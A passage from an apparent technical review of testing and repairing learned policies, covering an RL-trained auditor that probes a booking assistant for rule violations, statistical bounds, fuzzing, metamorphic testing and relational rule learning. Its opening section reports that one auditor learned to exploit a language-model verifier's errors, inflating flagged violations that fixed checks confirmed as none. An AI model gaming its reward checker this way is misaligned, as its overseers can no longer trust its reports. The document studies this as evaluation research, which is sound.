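Here v_i is 1 if the verifier finds requirement i broken in the current turn and 0 otherwise, and n_i counts how many times this has happened in the conversation. Breaking one requirement of severity 4 three times earns 4 + 2 + 0 = 6 points, while breaking three different requirements of that severity earns 12. Without this discount, the auditor could collect its reward by repeating one easy violation. Other terms reward new kinds of violation and progress towards bookings, and penalise messages that no customer would write.

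The next table shows how many of the 20 requirements each tester got the assistant to break at least once in 50 conversations. Fixed programs did all the checking.

| Tester | Requirements broken |
|---|---|
| fixed scripts | 1 (5%) |
| untrained model, 30 billion parameters | 7 (35%) |
| the same model with example dialogues | 9 (45%) |
| best trained auditors, 4 billion parameters | 11 (55%) |
| fixed scripts by an expert who knew what triggers each violation | 11 (55%) |
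| untrained model playing a cooperative customer | 12 (60%) |

The trained auditor found 11 times as many kinds of violation as the fixed scripts. Against an assistant built on a Gemma model, a family not used in the auditor's training, it found eight kinds and the scripts found one. Both ratios have a baseline of only one kind, and each comes from one target model. The last row also qualifies them, because an ordinary customer trying to complete a booking exposed violations of one more requirement than the trained auditor did. On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark by other researchers, training raised the number of requirements the auditor found violated only from two to three of ten, although the number of violations rose from 13 to 29.

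The verifiers were the weakest part of the training. Four of them relied partly on a language model's judgement. Two researchers checked 208 of these judgements by hand and agreed with each other on all but one, but the language model matched them only 39.6% of the time. It flagged 159 violations, and they confirmed 38. One version of the auditor learned to exploit these errors. During its training, the number of bookings or changes flagged as made without confirmation rose from 133 to 302, but a fixed check of the tool calls confirmed none of them. The researchers therefore rescored everything with fixed programs, which can miss violations that depend on meaning.

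The auditor also failed to test many of the most serious requirements. Over 90% of the assistant's tool calls were searches, and most of the limits on bookings apply only once it tries to book. In one conversation, the auditor kept asking for eight seats, but the assistant never called the booking tool, so the test could not show whether it would respect the passenger limit.

PROBE also finds only violations of requirements that somebody has written down. None of the 20 requirements would catch a booking assistant that praised Nazis to a bored traveller, so a developer who fine-tuned the assistant on example answers would still need the broader tests.

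## Which tests expose such a rule by running the policy?

The simplest test is to run the policy on randomly drawn cases and count its failures. Suppose n independent trials produce none. A policy with failure rate p passes all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

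After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. After 20 trials without a failure, which are easier to arrange with a physical robot, it is 14%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. One failure in 300 trials raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

The bound applies only to the distribution that the trials came from. Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues make the same objection to average scores in *Beyond Value* (2022), because a good average gives little evidence about situations outside the test distribution. In the Spanner corridor, trials with two nuts never reveal the fault, however many are run. If each trial has a 1% chance of having three nuts and three spanners, 100 trials miss the fault 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and 300 trials miss it 5% of the time.

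A tester could instead draw the number of nuts evenly from one to ten, with one spanner for each nut. The faulty policy fails at eight of the ten sizes, so two trials miss the fault only 4% of the time. To estimate the failure rate in use, the tester has to weight each size by how often it will come up. If 99% of real corridors have two nuts and 1% have three, that rate is 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 1%, compared with 80% in this test.

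### Statistical bounds for cloned robot policies

The robot experiments described earlier show that an upper bound on a policy's failure rate in one set of scenes can be a poor guide to its failure rate when the scenes change. With its direct route blocked, π0.5 succeeded in 199 of 200 runs in the original LIBERO scenes. If the runs were independent, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate there is 2.4%. With moved objects, the same modified policy missed in 68% of runs.

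Comparisons between two policies need a margin of error too. On the real arm, LangForce raised the number of successes from 71 to 97 out of 120, a gain of 22 percentage points. If the trials were independent, the approximate 95% interval for that gain is 10 to 33 points. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the true gain could be half the measured one.

Repeated testing can also invalidate a bound. A policy that fails 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If a developer tests up to 20 such policies and releases the first to pass, the chance of releasing one is 1 − 0.951²⁰, or 63%. The developer therefore has to run fresh trials on the chosen policy.

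Simulation makes it practical to run many trials. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) describes one such method, deep statistical model checking. A program simulates a formal model of the task, using the network to choose every action, and estimates how often a run violates a requirement, with a margin of error. Its inventors tried it on a simplified racing task in which a car has to reach a goal without hitting a wall. Unlike an exhaustive proof, the method leaves some chance of error, and somebody has to write the formal model first.

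### Breaking a suspected correlation

Random trials are inefficient if the tester already suspects a particular cue. Researchers have developed several targeted tests, mostly for policies trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a policy learns from rewards in trial runs. Most of these tests also work on clones because they only require running the policy, but a clone may fail more or less often than the policies in the published experiments.

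*ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) tests a cue by changing it and leaving the rest of the state alone. The program starts from *critical states*, which have a higher expected reward than any state one action away. These tend to be moments when the policy is about to complete part of its task. In each critical state, the program changes one variable at a time and keeps the change only if the resulting state is novel enough. Novelty is 1/√n for a state that the policy visited n times in recorded runs, and 1 for a state it never visited. The experiments required a novelty above 0.9, so a state qualified if the policy had visited it at most once.

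The program then runs the policy from the altered state for a few steps. A low reward may mean the policy depended on a cue that no longer holds, or that the change made the task impossible. To distinguish the two, the program also runs comparison policies from the same state. It has trained these with some variables hidden, using the masks of de Haan and colleagues. If one of them does much better, the task was possible, and the first policy was probably relying on the wrong variable. A person then examines the flagged states and decides which variables the policy should use there.

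In the first experiment, a taxi picks up a passenger in a 5×5 grid and drives to one of four destinations. The researchers added a description of the passenger that was strongly correlated with the destination. They planted a fault by scrambling the destination during training, so that the policy had to rely on the description. The program found 16 critical states and tried about nine changes in each. It flagged four states, one for each destination, all with the taxi about to drop off its passenger. A comparison policy that could not see the description did better in these states. The program flagged none of the pick-ups, where the destination does not matter yet.

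In the second experiment, a car drives behind another vehicle towards a traffic light. The researchers scrambled the colour of the light during training, and the policy learned to copy the vehicle in front. The program flagged the state in which the light is red and the vehicle in front drives on, because the policy follows it through. In that state, a comparison policy that ignored the other vehicle's action stopped. But hiding that action everywhere would be a mistake, because the car needs it in other situations to avoid a collision. The method from de Haan and colleagues chooses one mask for the whole task, so it could not hide the action in some situations and show it in others.

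After the researchers retrained both policies to use the suggested variables in the flagged situations, the program flagged nothing. For the traffic task, they also added vehicles that sometimes ran red lights, so the new data may account for part of the improvement. The test was easier than a real audit because the researchers knew the faults in advance. They trained comparison policies for only four of the 32 combinations of variables in the taxi task and three of the 64 in the traffic task.

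A test that changes one variable at a time would miss the corridor rule. Suppose the worker stands at the first of two spanners with nothing in hand, and there are two nuts at the gate. If the tester puts two spanners in his hand, the clone leaves the one on the floor but still tightens both nuts, so the rule does not lower its reward. If the tester adds a third nut instead, no policy can finish the job with only two spanners. If the tester makes both changes, a policy that cannot see the count picks up the spanner and succeeds, while the clone walks past it and fails. Testing pairs of changes takes many more runs, since ten variables with ten values each allow 100 single changes and 4,500 pairs.

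### Searching for failures

If nobody suspects a particular cue, a program can search for starting states in which the policy fails. A *fuzzer* keeps a pool of starting states. It changes one at random, runs the policy from the new state, and adds that state to the pool if it looks promising. MDPFuzz, which Pang and colleagues introduced in 2022, favours states that lead to low rewards or new results. According to *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2024), MDPFuzz measures newness with a statistical model that estimates how likely a result was, given the earlier tests. An *evolutionary search* keeps a population of starting states, selects those from which the policy received the lowest rewards, and alters or combines them to make new ones.

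*Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of search with random testing on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft-landing task. The experiment varied only the initial push on the spacecraft. The policy landed safely after most pushes. The two searches found failures in distinct clusters, while random testing showed that the policy was especially unsafe when the push was down and to the right. A search that keeps returning to known failures can therefore give a misleading picture of where a policy fails. The proportion of failures it finds also doesn't estimate the failure rate, because the search deliberately looks for bad cases.

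Many failures can have a single cause. In the corridor, every instance with three or more nuts fails because of the same rule, so a list of a thousand failures may contain only one finding. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues therefore searched for failures that differ in how the policy behaves, in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They described each landing by the spacecraft's horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touches the ground, and divided the possible pairs of values into a 50×50 grid. An algorithm called MAP-Elites keeps the starting state with the lowest reward found so far for each cell, and creates new candidates by altering the states it has kept. A second algorithm, Novelty Search, ignores the reward and searches only for behaviour that differs from what it has already found.

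The researchers gave each method 5,000 tests on three tasks: Lunar Lander, a walking robot on uneven ground, and a taxi in a larger grid. The table compares each method with random testing by the number of different failing starts found.

| Search | Walking robot | Lunar Lander | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | +30% | up to +206% | up to +12% |
| Novelty Search | +56% | up to +152% | −23% |
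| MDPFuzz | +17% | about the same | −27% |

Only MAP-Elites beat random testing on all three tasks. On Lunar Lander, its failures also filled 189% more cells of the grid than random testing's did, and Novelty Search's filled 138% more. On the other two tasks, neither algorithm found a clearly greater variety of failures than random testing.

Variety also depends on the chosen description. The more varied Lunar Lander failures did not end in more varied ways. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the spacecraft touched down in different places but then often crashed against the same edge of the landscape. On the walking robot, Novelty Search found 90% more failures than random testing with one description and about 20% fewer with another.

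For the corridor, a tester could describe each run by the number of nuts and the number of spanners the worker brings to the gate. The failures would have three, four or more nuts but always two spanners, which points to the rule. But the search has to be able to add nuts and spanners, because it will never find a failure if it can only move two spanners around. In the methods that Mazouni and colleagues reviewed, people usually had to define the allowed changes for each task. Some methods also needed handwritten rules to keep the simulated situations realistic, such as a limit on how quickly the weather can change.

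### When a failure counts against the policy

An *oracle* is whatever decides whether a test passed, and testers call the difficulty of knowing the right result the *oracle problem*. A program can easily detect that a spacecraft has crashed, but it is harder to decide whether the policy could have prevented the crash. No policy can succeed in a corridor with three nuts and two spanners, so a failure there is not evidence of a faulty rule.

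Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging a Policy*, therefore count a state as a bug only if another policy would do better from it. Checking this exactly can take a lot of computation, because it is as hard as finding an optimal plan (*Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, 2023). But a partial check is often enough. If the policy fails and a planner finds any plan that succeeds, even an inefficient one, the failure was avoidable. If the planner runs out of time, we don't know whether the failure was avoidable.

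A planner can also locate the mistake within a run. When the worker stands at the gate with two spanners and three nuts, no plan can succeed, so the wrong action came earlier. It is the action he took in the last state from which a plan still existed, when he left the third spanner behind. Because a run that enters a dead end stays in one, the tester can find that state by binary search, which takes about eight calls to the planner for a run of 200 steps.

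This assumes that each action has a fixed outcome. If outcomes are uncertain, a good policy can fail through bad luck. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to safety in problems with uncertain outcomes.

When no planner can handle a task, the expert may have to judge the policy's actions. The tester should ask the expert whether the policy's action was acceptable as well as what they would have done, because an action can differ from the expert's choice and still be good. At the gate, for example, either nut is a good first choice.

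### Comparing a case with an easier one

*Metamorphic testing* avoids some of these difficulties. The tester doesn't need to know the right result for a case, only how the results of two related cases should compare. In *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022) applied this to policies by taking a case that the policy solves, making it easier, and running the policy again. If the policy now fails, the failure was avoidable, because a case that is easier than a solvable one must also be solvable. The tester needs no planner or expert to confirm this. They tried the method on three simple games, where they wrote the easier versions by hand, for example by making obstacles easier to avoid. For planning problems, *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* shows how a program can construct such pairs.

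Gross and colleagues used the method on Cart Pole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. They made the task easier by starting the pole closer to upright, and found over 100 pairs of starts in which the policy balanced the pole from the larger angle but failed from the smaller one. They do not say how many pairs they tried, so the failure rate is unknown.

Such a test depends on correctly identifying which starting states are easier. A pole that leans to the right may already be swinging back to the left. If it starts closer to upright with the same speed, it passes the vertical faster and may be harder to catch. A tester who changes only the angle could therefore report a bug that doesn't exist.

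Chance can produce false alarms as well. In *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*, Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2022) tested a policy on a version of Lunar Lander in which firing an engine has a partly random effect. They made the task easier by lowering the ground, which gives the spacecraft more time to land, so the policy should succeed at least as often. They ran it ten times from the original starting state and ten times from the easier one, then compared the number of safe landings.

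If the policy landed safely 70% of the time from both states, ten independent runs from each would still show fewer safe landings from the easier one about 40% of the time, purely by chance. The researchers therefore used the same ten random seeds for both states. A seed determines the sequence of random numbers in a simulation, so the two runs in each pair faced the same chance events.

They also tested the reverse, that raising the ground should not help. They ran 5,000 tests for each of the two requirements and found 3,459 different violations on average. The starting states came from two hours of fuzzing, so this number is not a failure rate for ordinary landings either.

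The researchers then trained ten policies normally and ten with some episodes starting from states where the current policy had violated a requirement. They compared the policies with the fewest violations from each pair of training runs. Starting from these states led to fewer violations in eight pairs and the same number in two, without a general loss of reward. For a clone, the equivalent would be to have the expert demonstrate what to do in the failing cases.

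Some related cases should be equally hard. For example, Lam and colleagues studied an agent that plays a strategy game with two identical lanes, where swapping the lanes should not change the agent's estimate of the chance of winning. AI researchers used this and other handwritten rules to find previously unknown flaws. However, the rules check the agent's predictions about future states, which a typical clone does not make.

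Testing robot policies on easier versions of a task would catch some of their faults. For example, π0.5 tended to freeze when the lemon was already in the basket, although packing the one remaining fruit should have been easier than packing both.

In the corridor, however, the test finds nothing. The clone solves every instance with one or two nuts and fails every one with more. If the tester removes a nut from an instance the clone solves, or adds a spanner to it, the clone still solves it. The clone gets worse as the task gets harder, as a tester would expect of a sound policy with limited ability.

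### Why the verdict depends on the next decisions

A planner can show that an action was wrong by finding a better one, but the better action may help only if the right decisions follow it. In a corridor with three nuts, the clone succeeds if the tester makes it pick up the third spanner. With four nuts and four spanners, the clone still fails after that correction because it walks past the fourth spanner. A test that corrects one action at a time would find the mistake with three nuts but miss it with four.

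Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Inaction a Mistake?*, measured this effect in 50 trading policies trained by reinforcement learning. The policies traded in a simulated market where each trade costs money, so doing nothing is often right. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected reward if the trader takes action a in state s and then follows a near-optimal reference strategy. Let Qᵇ(s, a) be the expected reward if the old policy resumes after that action. A trade can have a higher Q* than doing nothing but a lower Qᵇ.

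Suppose opening a position costs 1, closing it costs 1, and holding it earns 1 per day. Holding it for four days gains 4 − 2 = 2. If the old policy resumes control and closes the position after one day, the result is 1 − 2 = −1. The reference's recommendation to make the trade is then correct, but the old policy would lose money by following it.

The researchers first compared the 50 policies with a reference that had more information about the market. By the reference's estimates, 49 policies missed a substantial share of the gains available from trading. That number fell to 38 when the researchers averaged the reference's values over what each policy could observe. They then calculated what would happen if these policies made the recommended trade once and carried on as before. For 99.3% of the apparently missed gains, the trade would have been worse than doing nothing. But when the researchers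 used the recommended rule for every decision, all 50 policies improved.

These figures are for the noisiest market signal tested, but they show that correcting a single action is a poor test of a rule. A correction that helps shows that the original action was a mistake, but the rule may still be wrong even if the correction doesn't help. To find out, the tester has to replace the rule throughout the run.

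A policy's score can improve after the replacement even if the tester found the wrong fault. Zeng and colleagues added a handwritten trading rule to 50 policies and replayed Bitcoin prices from 2025. With the rule, 46 of them did better, and the average gain was 1.35% a day. But the whole gain came from lower trading costs, and earnings before costs fell slightly, so the replay doesn't show that the new rule recognised good trades.

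### What each test needs and misses

None of these tests requires access to the policy's weights, so the buyer of a closed product could run most of them with a simulator that allows changes to the starting state. The table compares the tests on the corridor rule.

| Test | What the tester needs | When it exposes "two is enough" | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random trials | many runs and a way to recognise failure | when some trials have at least three nuts and enough spanners | rare cases and cases outside the test distribution |
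| Changing a suspected cue | control over the state, a named suspect and comparison policies | when the tester changes both the worker's spanners and the number of nuts | cues that nobody suspects |
| Search | a fast simulator, a way to recognise failure and a list of allowed changes | when the changes can add nuts and spanners | situations that the changes cannot produce |
| Comparison with an easier case | control over the state and a reliable idea of what is easier | never | rules that fail only in harder cases |
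| Planner or expert | a model of the task, or the expert's time | when somebody supplies a case with three nuts | cases that nobody submits |

Unless the trials are drawn purely at random from a fixed distribution, the tester has to decide what to vary. Anything that stays the same in all the demonstrations is a candidate. In the corridor recordings, the candidates include the one-way path and the numbers of nuts and spanners. The path will also be one-way in use, so the tester needs to vary only the two numbers.

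## How does relational rule learning find and repair an over-general rule?

A failed test shows one case where a policy goes wrong, but not which rule caused the failure. If the policy consists of written rules, a program can add the failed case to its examples and learn the rules again. Such programs usually learn *relational rules*, which refer to objects by their properties and relations, so they apply to any number of objects.

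In *Learning action strategies for planning domains*, Khardon (1999) gave a learning program a description of a planning domain and some solved problems. The program produced a policy in the form of an ordered list of rules. At each step, the policy takes the action of the first rule whose conditions hold. In a domain where a gripper rearranges blocks, for example, one rule puts the held block on a second block if the second block is clear, is already in its final place, and is the block the held one should sit on in the goal. To learn the list, the program enumerates every rule up to a certain size, keeps the one that best fits the examples, sets aside the examples that rule covers, and repeats with the rest.

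Martín and Geffner (2004) summarise Khardon's results in *Learning Generalized Policies from Planning Examples Using Concept Languages*. The policy, trained on 4,800 solved eight-block problems, solved 79% of problems with eight blocks, 60% with 15 and 48% with 20. The planner it learned from solved none of the large problems. But Khardon had to define helpful predicates by hand, such as "in place" for a block that doesn't need to move again.

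Martín and Geffner wrote their rules in a language for describing classes of objects that let the program construct notions like "in place" by itself. They also changed what counts as a mistake by recording, for every state in the solved problems, *all* the actions that begin a shortest plan, not only the one the teacher took. A rule covers a state if at least one object belongs to the rule's class, and covers it correctly only if the action is on the recorded list for every object in the class. Every recorded state therefore contains negative examples. Under this labelling, tightening either nut first would be correct in the Spanner corridor, but picking up a spare spanner would be a mistake because it wastes a step.

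A policy learned from 1,086 examples, generated from fifty random five-block problems, solved about 99% of new problems at every size tested. To repair the remaining failures, Martín and Geffner took the 9 of 1,000 five-block problems that the policy had failed, solved them with a planner, and found 17 states that the policy had handled wrongly. They added these states to the examples and ran the learner again. The table shows the percentage of problems solved after several such rounds.

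| Examples in training | Solved with 5 blocks | Solved with 15 blocks | Solved with 25 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,086 (before any repair) | 99.1 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| 1,103 (first repair) | 96.8 | 67.0 | 38.4 |
| 1,139 (second repair) | 95.2 | 55.8 | 32.2 |
| 1,194 (third repair) | 100 | 91.6 | 87.6 |
| 1,282 (last but one) | 99.4 | 81.2 | 69.4 |
| 1,288 (last repair) | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The first repair corrected all 17 known mistakes but made the policy far worse. Martín and Geffner suggest that the added examples unbalanced the training set because they were unusually difficult. After seven rounds, the policy solved every test problem, including some with 200 blocks. A developer who had tested the first repair only on five-block problems would have seen a drop of about two percentage points and missed the collapse on larger ones. A repaired policy therefore needs to be retested on the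 whole set of tests, not only on the cases that prompted the repair.

### Policies as rules about features

Bonet and Geffner build the search for counterexamples into the learning program. Their rules refer to *features*, which are functions of the state. A feature's value is either true or false or a non-negative whole number, such as the number of spanners at the worker's location. The program generates a large pool of features from the predicates in the domain description and gives each a penalty that grows with the length of its definition.

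A rule consists of conditions and effects. A condition can require a true-or-false feature to be true or false, or a number to be zero or positive, but it can't refer to any other value. An effect requires a feature to rise, fall, become true or become false, or allows it to change in any way. Features not listed in the effects must stay the same. A rule permits every step that changes the features as its effects specify, without naming an action.

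*Learning General Policies from Small Examples Without Supervision* gives a learned Spanner policy of this kind. The policy uses three features: the number of loose nuts, the number of objects the worker isn't holding, and whether his location is empty. If the location is empty, the policy lets him move. Otherwise, it permits only steps that lower one of the two numbers, which means picking up a spanner or tightening a nut. Walking past a spanner lowers neither, so the policy forbids it.

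Such a policy often permits several steps in the same state, and it solves an instance only if *every* run it permits ends at the goal. To solve a whole family, then, every permitted run in every instance must be closed (it always has a next step while the goal is still reachable), safe (it never enters a dead end) and acyclic (it never runs forever).

The 2021 paper enforced all three at once. It translated the choice of features and steps into one large logic problem and used a general-purpose solver on it. The method finds a policy whenever the pool contains suitable features, but it needs a complete list of the states in every training instance. In the published experiments, it handled at most about 2,000 features and 6,000 distinct states. Bonet and Geffner gave up the guarantee of finding a policy so they could handle larger problems. Their core program, GENEX, ensures that the policy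 is acyclic, and a second program, WRAPPER, tries to make it safe and closed.

### How GENEX chooses the features

GENEX receives a pool of features, a set of good steps that the policy must permit, and a set of bad steps that it must forbid. It looks for a cheap selection of features that meets three requirements:

- In every good step, at least one selected feature changes.
- For every pair of a bad step and a good step, at least one selected feature changes differently in the two.
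- For every pair of a goal state and a non-goal state among the good steps, at least one selected feature is zero (or false) in one and positive (or true) in the other.

Each requirement can be written as a set S of features, any one of which would satisfy it. If 𝓗 is the collection of all these sets and c(f) is the cost of feature f, the task is to find a selection G with

$$G \cap S \neq \emptyset \ \text{ for every } S \in \mathcal{H}, \qquad \sum_{f \in G} c(f) \ \text{ as small as possible.}$$

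Computer scientists call this a *hitting-set problem*, because G must contain at least one feature from every set. Finding the solution with the lowest total weight can take a very long time, so GENEX uses a greedy method. It repeatedly adds the feature that appears in the most remaining sets per unit of weight, together with any others needed to guarantee termination. The total weight is usually low, but not always the lowest possible. GENEX then turns every good step into a rule. The conditions record whether each selected feature was zero or positive before the step, and the effects record how it changed. Steps with the same conditions and effects produce the same rule, so a long plan may need only a few rules.

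The termination guarantee depends on every number having a lower and an upper limit in any given instance. If no rule raises the number of loose nuts, that number can change only finitely often. A feature that both rises and falls is also acceptable if it moves in only one direction while another feature, already known to change only finitely often, stays fixed. Bonet and Geffner call a policy *stratified* if its features can be ordered so that this argument works and every rule changes at least one feature. They prove that every run of a stratified policy ends, whatever the instance.

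In the earlier example of a gripper that uncovers a block, the order excludes a policy that lets the gripper put a block down anywhere. Under that policy, the features for whether the gripper holds a block and how many blocks are above the target both keep changing. Proving that either feature eventually stops changing would require already knowing that the other does, and GENEX rejects such circular arguments. An older test for termination accepts a few more policies, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of features, while GENEX runs in polynomial time. If GENEX reports failure, no stratified policy with features from the pool meets all its requirements.

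### How WRAPPER finds the missing negative example

Bonet and Geffner prove that GENEX would always produce a correct policy for the training instances if it received one good step from every state that is neither a goal nor a dead end, and every step that leads from such a state into a dead end. Collecting all these steps would again require a complete list of states. WRAPPER instead begins with a single plan and no bad steps, and adds examples only when the policy fails:

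1. A planner solves one training instance, and the steps of its plan become the good steps.
2. GENEX learns a policy from the current steps, and WRAPPER runs it on that instance.
3. If a run enters a dead end, WRAPPER adds the step that led there to the bad steps and returns to GENEX.
4. If a run reaches a state in which the policy permits nothing, WRAPPER asks the planner for a next step, adds it to the good steps and returns to GENEX.
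5. If the policy solves the instance, WRAPPER tests it on all the training instances. If it fails on one of them, WRAPPER starts again with a different instance.

If no single instance leads to a policy that solves all the instances, WRAPPER combines the plans from several. It treats a state as a dead end if the planner finds no plan from that state.

Suppose a corridor has one spanner at each of three locations and three nuts at the gate. The planner's solution has ten steps: four walks, three pick-ups and three tightenings. GENEX might first select three features: the number d of locations still ahead, the number h of spanners not in hand, and the number n of loose nuts. The ten steps would then produce four rules.

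| Steps in the plan | Conditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| three walks, each to a spanner | d > 0, h > 0, n > 0 | d falls |
| three pick-ups | d > 0, h > 0, n > 0 | h falls |
| the walk to the gate | d > 0, h = 0, n > 0 | d falls |
| three tightenings | d = 0, h = 0, n > 0 | n falls |

The top two rules have the same conditions, so while any spanner is still on the floor, the policy lets the worker either pick up a spanner or walk on. The policy is over-general, even though all ten steps of the plan fit it. Suppose that in a trial run the worker picks up two spanners and walks past the third. The planner finds no plan from the gate, so WRAPPER adds the step from the third location to the gate as a bad step, the negative example that was missing from the demonstrations.

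GENEX now has to separate the bad step from each of the ten good ones. The three existing features aren't enough, because d falls and h and n stay the same on both the bad step and a good walk. One feature that helps is c, the number of spanners at the worker's location, which rises or stays at zero on a good walk but falls from one to zero on the bad one. Once GENEX selects c, the conditions of every rule also record whether c was zero. All four walks in the plan began at locations without a spanner, so all the walking rules now include the condition c = 0. The policy therefore lets the worker walk on only when there is no spanner at his location, as the expert does. Although the bad step involved only the third spanner, the new condition forbids walking past any spanner, however many the worker already carries.

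The new feature, c, also passes the termination test. It rises on walks and falls on pick-ups, but every pick-up lowers h, which no rule raises, so c never falls while h stays the same.

The repaired policy still has an over-specific rule. In this corridor, every walk while spanners remained on the floor led to another spanner, so the rule for such walks requires c to rise. The worker would therefore stop in front of an empty location between two spanners. Suppose the training set includes a corridor with such a location, two spanners and two nuts. WRAPPER finds the failure in step 5 and starts again from that corridor's plan, which contains walks where c rises and walks where it stays at zero. After WRAPPER finds the bad step again, the resulting policy solves both corridors.

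The choice of language also affects which rules GENEX can learn. The clone's rule "walk on if you carry at least two spanners" needs a comparison with two, but these conditions can only test whether a number is zero. GENEX therefore can't learn that rule unless the pool contains a more complicated feature that is positive only for two or more spanners. It could still learn "walk on if you carry at least one". That rule is always right in corridors with one nut, so no trial run there would reach a dead end and WRAPPER would have nothing to correct. The training set therefore needs at least one corridor with two nuts. With WRAPPER, developers don't have to write the negative examples themselves, but they still have to supply an instance in which the faulty rule leads to a dead end.

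### Results on 34 planning problems

Bonet and Geffner tested the method on 34 problem families and obtained policies for 20 of them. For 14 of these, the final policy came from a single plan plus any steps WRAPPER added, and five needed only one call to GENEX. The other six families needed plans from several instances. The method finished within ten minutes for 13 families.

For Spanner, WRAPPER needed only one bad step as a negative example. The policy it learned from the first instance failed elsewhere, so it moved to a second instance and then learned a policy with three features and three rules that solved all 270 training instances. This took three and a half minutes, most of it spent checking the policy. Other families with dead ends needed at most four negative examples.

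The table compares Spanner with four other families. "Steps" are the examples used in the final call to GENEX, and the last column shows how the policy did on instances much larger than the training instances.

| Family | Training instances | Good steps | Bad steps | Rules | Larger instances solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper (carry balls to another room) | 5 | 19 | 0 | 4 | 100% of 30 |
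| Spanner | 270 | 10 | 1 | 3 | not tested |
| Blocks (put one given block on another) | 94 | 10 | 0 | 7 | 100% of 30 |
| Childsnack (serve sandwiches to children) | 10 | 15 | 0 | 8 | 41.7% of 120 |
| Sokoban (push one stone to its goal) | 8 | 94 | 4 | 50 | not tested |

The Sokoban policy solves its eight training instances, but Bonet and Geffner call it highly overfitted. Learning it took 309 calls to GENEX and almost eight hours, and its 50 rules average fewer than two good steps each. Although the policy is written in logic, few people could tell by reading it what it would do on a new board. A low number of examples per rule is not a reliable warning sign, though, since the Blocks policy has seven rules from ten steps and still solved every larger instance.

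Childsnack is the more important warning for an audit, because the policy showed no problem in training. WRAPPER had run it on all ten training instances and found it closed (no state lacked a permitted step), safe (no dead ends) and acyclic (no loops). But the policy solved only 50 of the 120 larger instances, even with a short search allowed wherever it offered no next step. Those three properties were established only for the training instances, whereas the termination guarantee extends to every instance because it follows from the form of the rules.

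Across the larger tests, 13 of 14 policies solved every instance, ten of them without any search. The other three, for sliding-tile puzzles and for arranging a full set of blocks, needed the short search in some states, so they also had gaps.

The method found no policy for the remaining 14 families. Three runs reached the 12-hour limit. In the other 11, the planner supplied a good step that changed none of the features in the pool, so no rule could describe it. Bonet and Geffner believe that longer definitions would not help in most of these cases, because the grammar can't express the necessary features. It can express only what two-variable logic with counting can, a limit it shares with the graph neural networks that many researchers use to learn planning policies. This is a form of the plain inability described earlier for parcel delivery. One advantage of the symbolic method is that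 it stops and reports the step it can't describe.

Developers can also write the negative examples themselves, as in the corridor-painting problem, where a plan had to fail on a one-cell corridor. Segovia-Aguas and colleagues tested whether this helps a program find general plans for six tasks within ten minutes. With negative examples and full detection of failures, the program found a plan more often in two tasks (from 81% to 90% of attempts, and from 31% to 45%). It did worse in three, including one where its success rate fell from 25% to zero, and equally well in the last. Checking that a plan fails on the negative examples makes the search larger, which can take more time than the examples save.

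### Rules for highway driving

In planning problems, a planner can supply negative examples by deciding which states are dead ends. A learner for driving needs another source, because recordings of competent drivers contain few lane changes that drivers shouldn't make. In *Symbolic Imitation Learning*, Sharifi and Fallah (2023) drew their examples from their own knowledge of driving rather than from recorded drivers, despite the method's name. They described about 1,000 traffic situations and labelled each by hand for every rule they wanted, for example by marking whether a change to the right lane was unsafe.

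The learner was Popper, an ILP system that improves its guesses by learning from failed ones. It proposes a set of rules and tests it on the examples. If the rules cover a negative example, they are too general, and Popper also discards everything more general. If they miss a positive example, it discards everything more specific. Sharifi and Fallah gave it between 25 and 43 candidate predicates per rule. These state, for instance, whether each of eight zones around the car is occupied, whether the vehicle there is faster or slower, and whether there is a lane on that side. Popper learned each of the ten rules in less than five seconds, and all of them fitted their examples perfectly. The rule for the right lane is

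`rlc_isUnsafe :- right_isBusy ; not(right_isValid).`

where the semicolon means "or". A change to the right is unsafe if the space on the right is occupied or if there is no lane.

Popper probably recovered rules that the researchers already had in mind, so its perfect fit is less impressive than it sounds. The rule for preferring the left lane tests three yes-or-no facts, and 128 of its 1,024 examples (one in eight) are positive. The rule for preferring the right lane tests five, and 32 of 1,024 examples (one in 32) are positive. These are exactly the proportions one would expect if the labels came from applying the same rules to every combination of facts.

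Written rules do have the advantage that a reader can look for cases where they go wrong. The learned rule for preferring the left lane is

`llc_isBetter :- front_isBusy, not(left_isBusy), not(frontLeft_isBusy).`

The rule recommends changing lanes to the left whenever there is a vehicle in front and the left side is free. It doesn't require the vehicle in front to be slower, so it also applies when that vehicle is pulling away and there is no reason to overtake. Sharifi and Fallah wanted the car to avoid unnecessary lane changes, so the rule is over-general by their standard, unless one of the handwritten rules they added later corrects it. The rule fits all 1,024 examples because the fault is in the labels.

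The rules and a neural clone each drove 50 stretches of 2.1 km in each direction, in traffic from highD, a collection of vehicle movements recorded by drones above German motorways. The clone had learned lane changes from over 160,000 recorded state-action pairs, all from traffic moving from left to right. The rules caused no collisions, while the clone caused six in the direction it had learned and eight in the other. The rule-following car changed lanes 78 times in total, compared with seven for the clone, and drove about 7 km/h faster on average.

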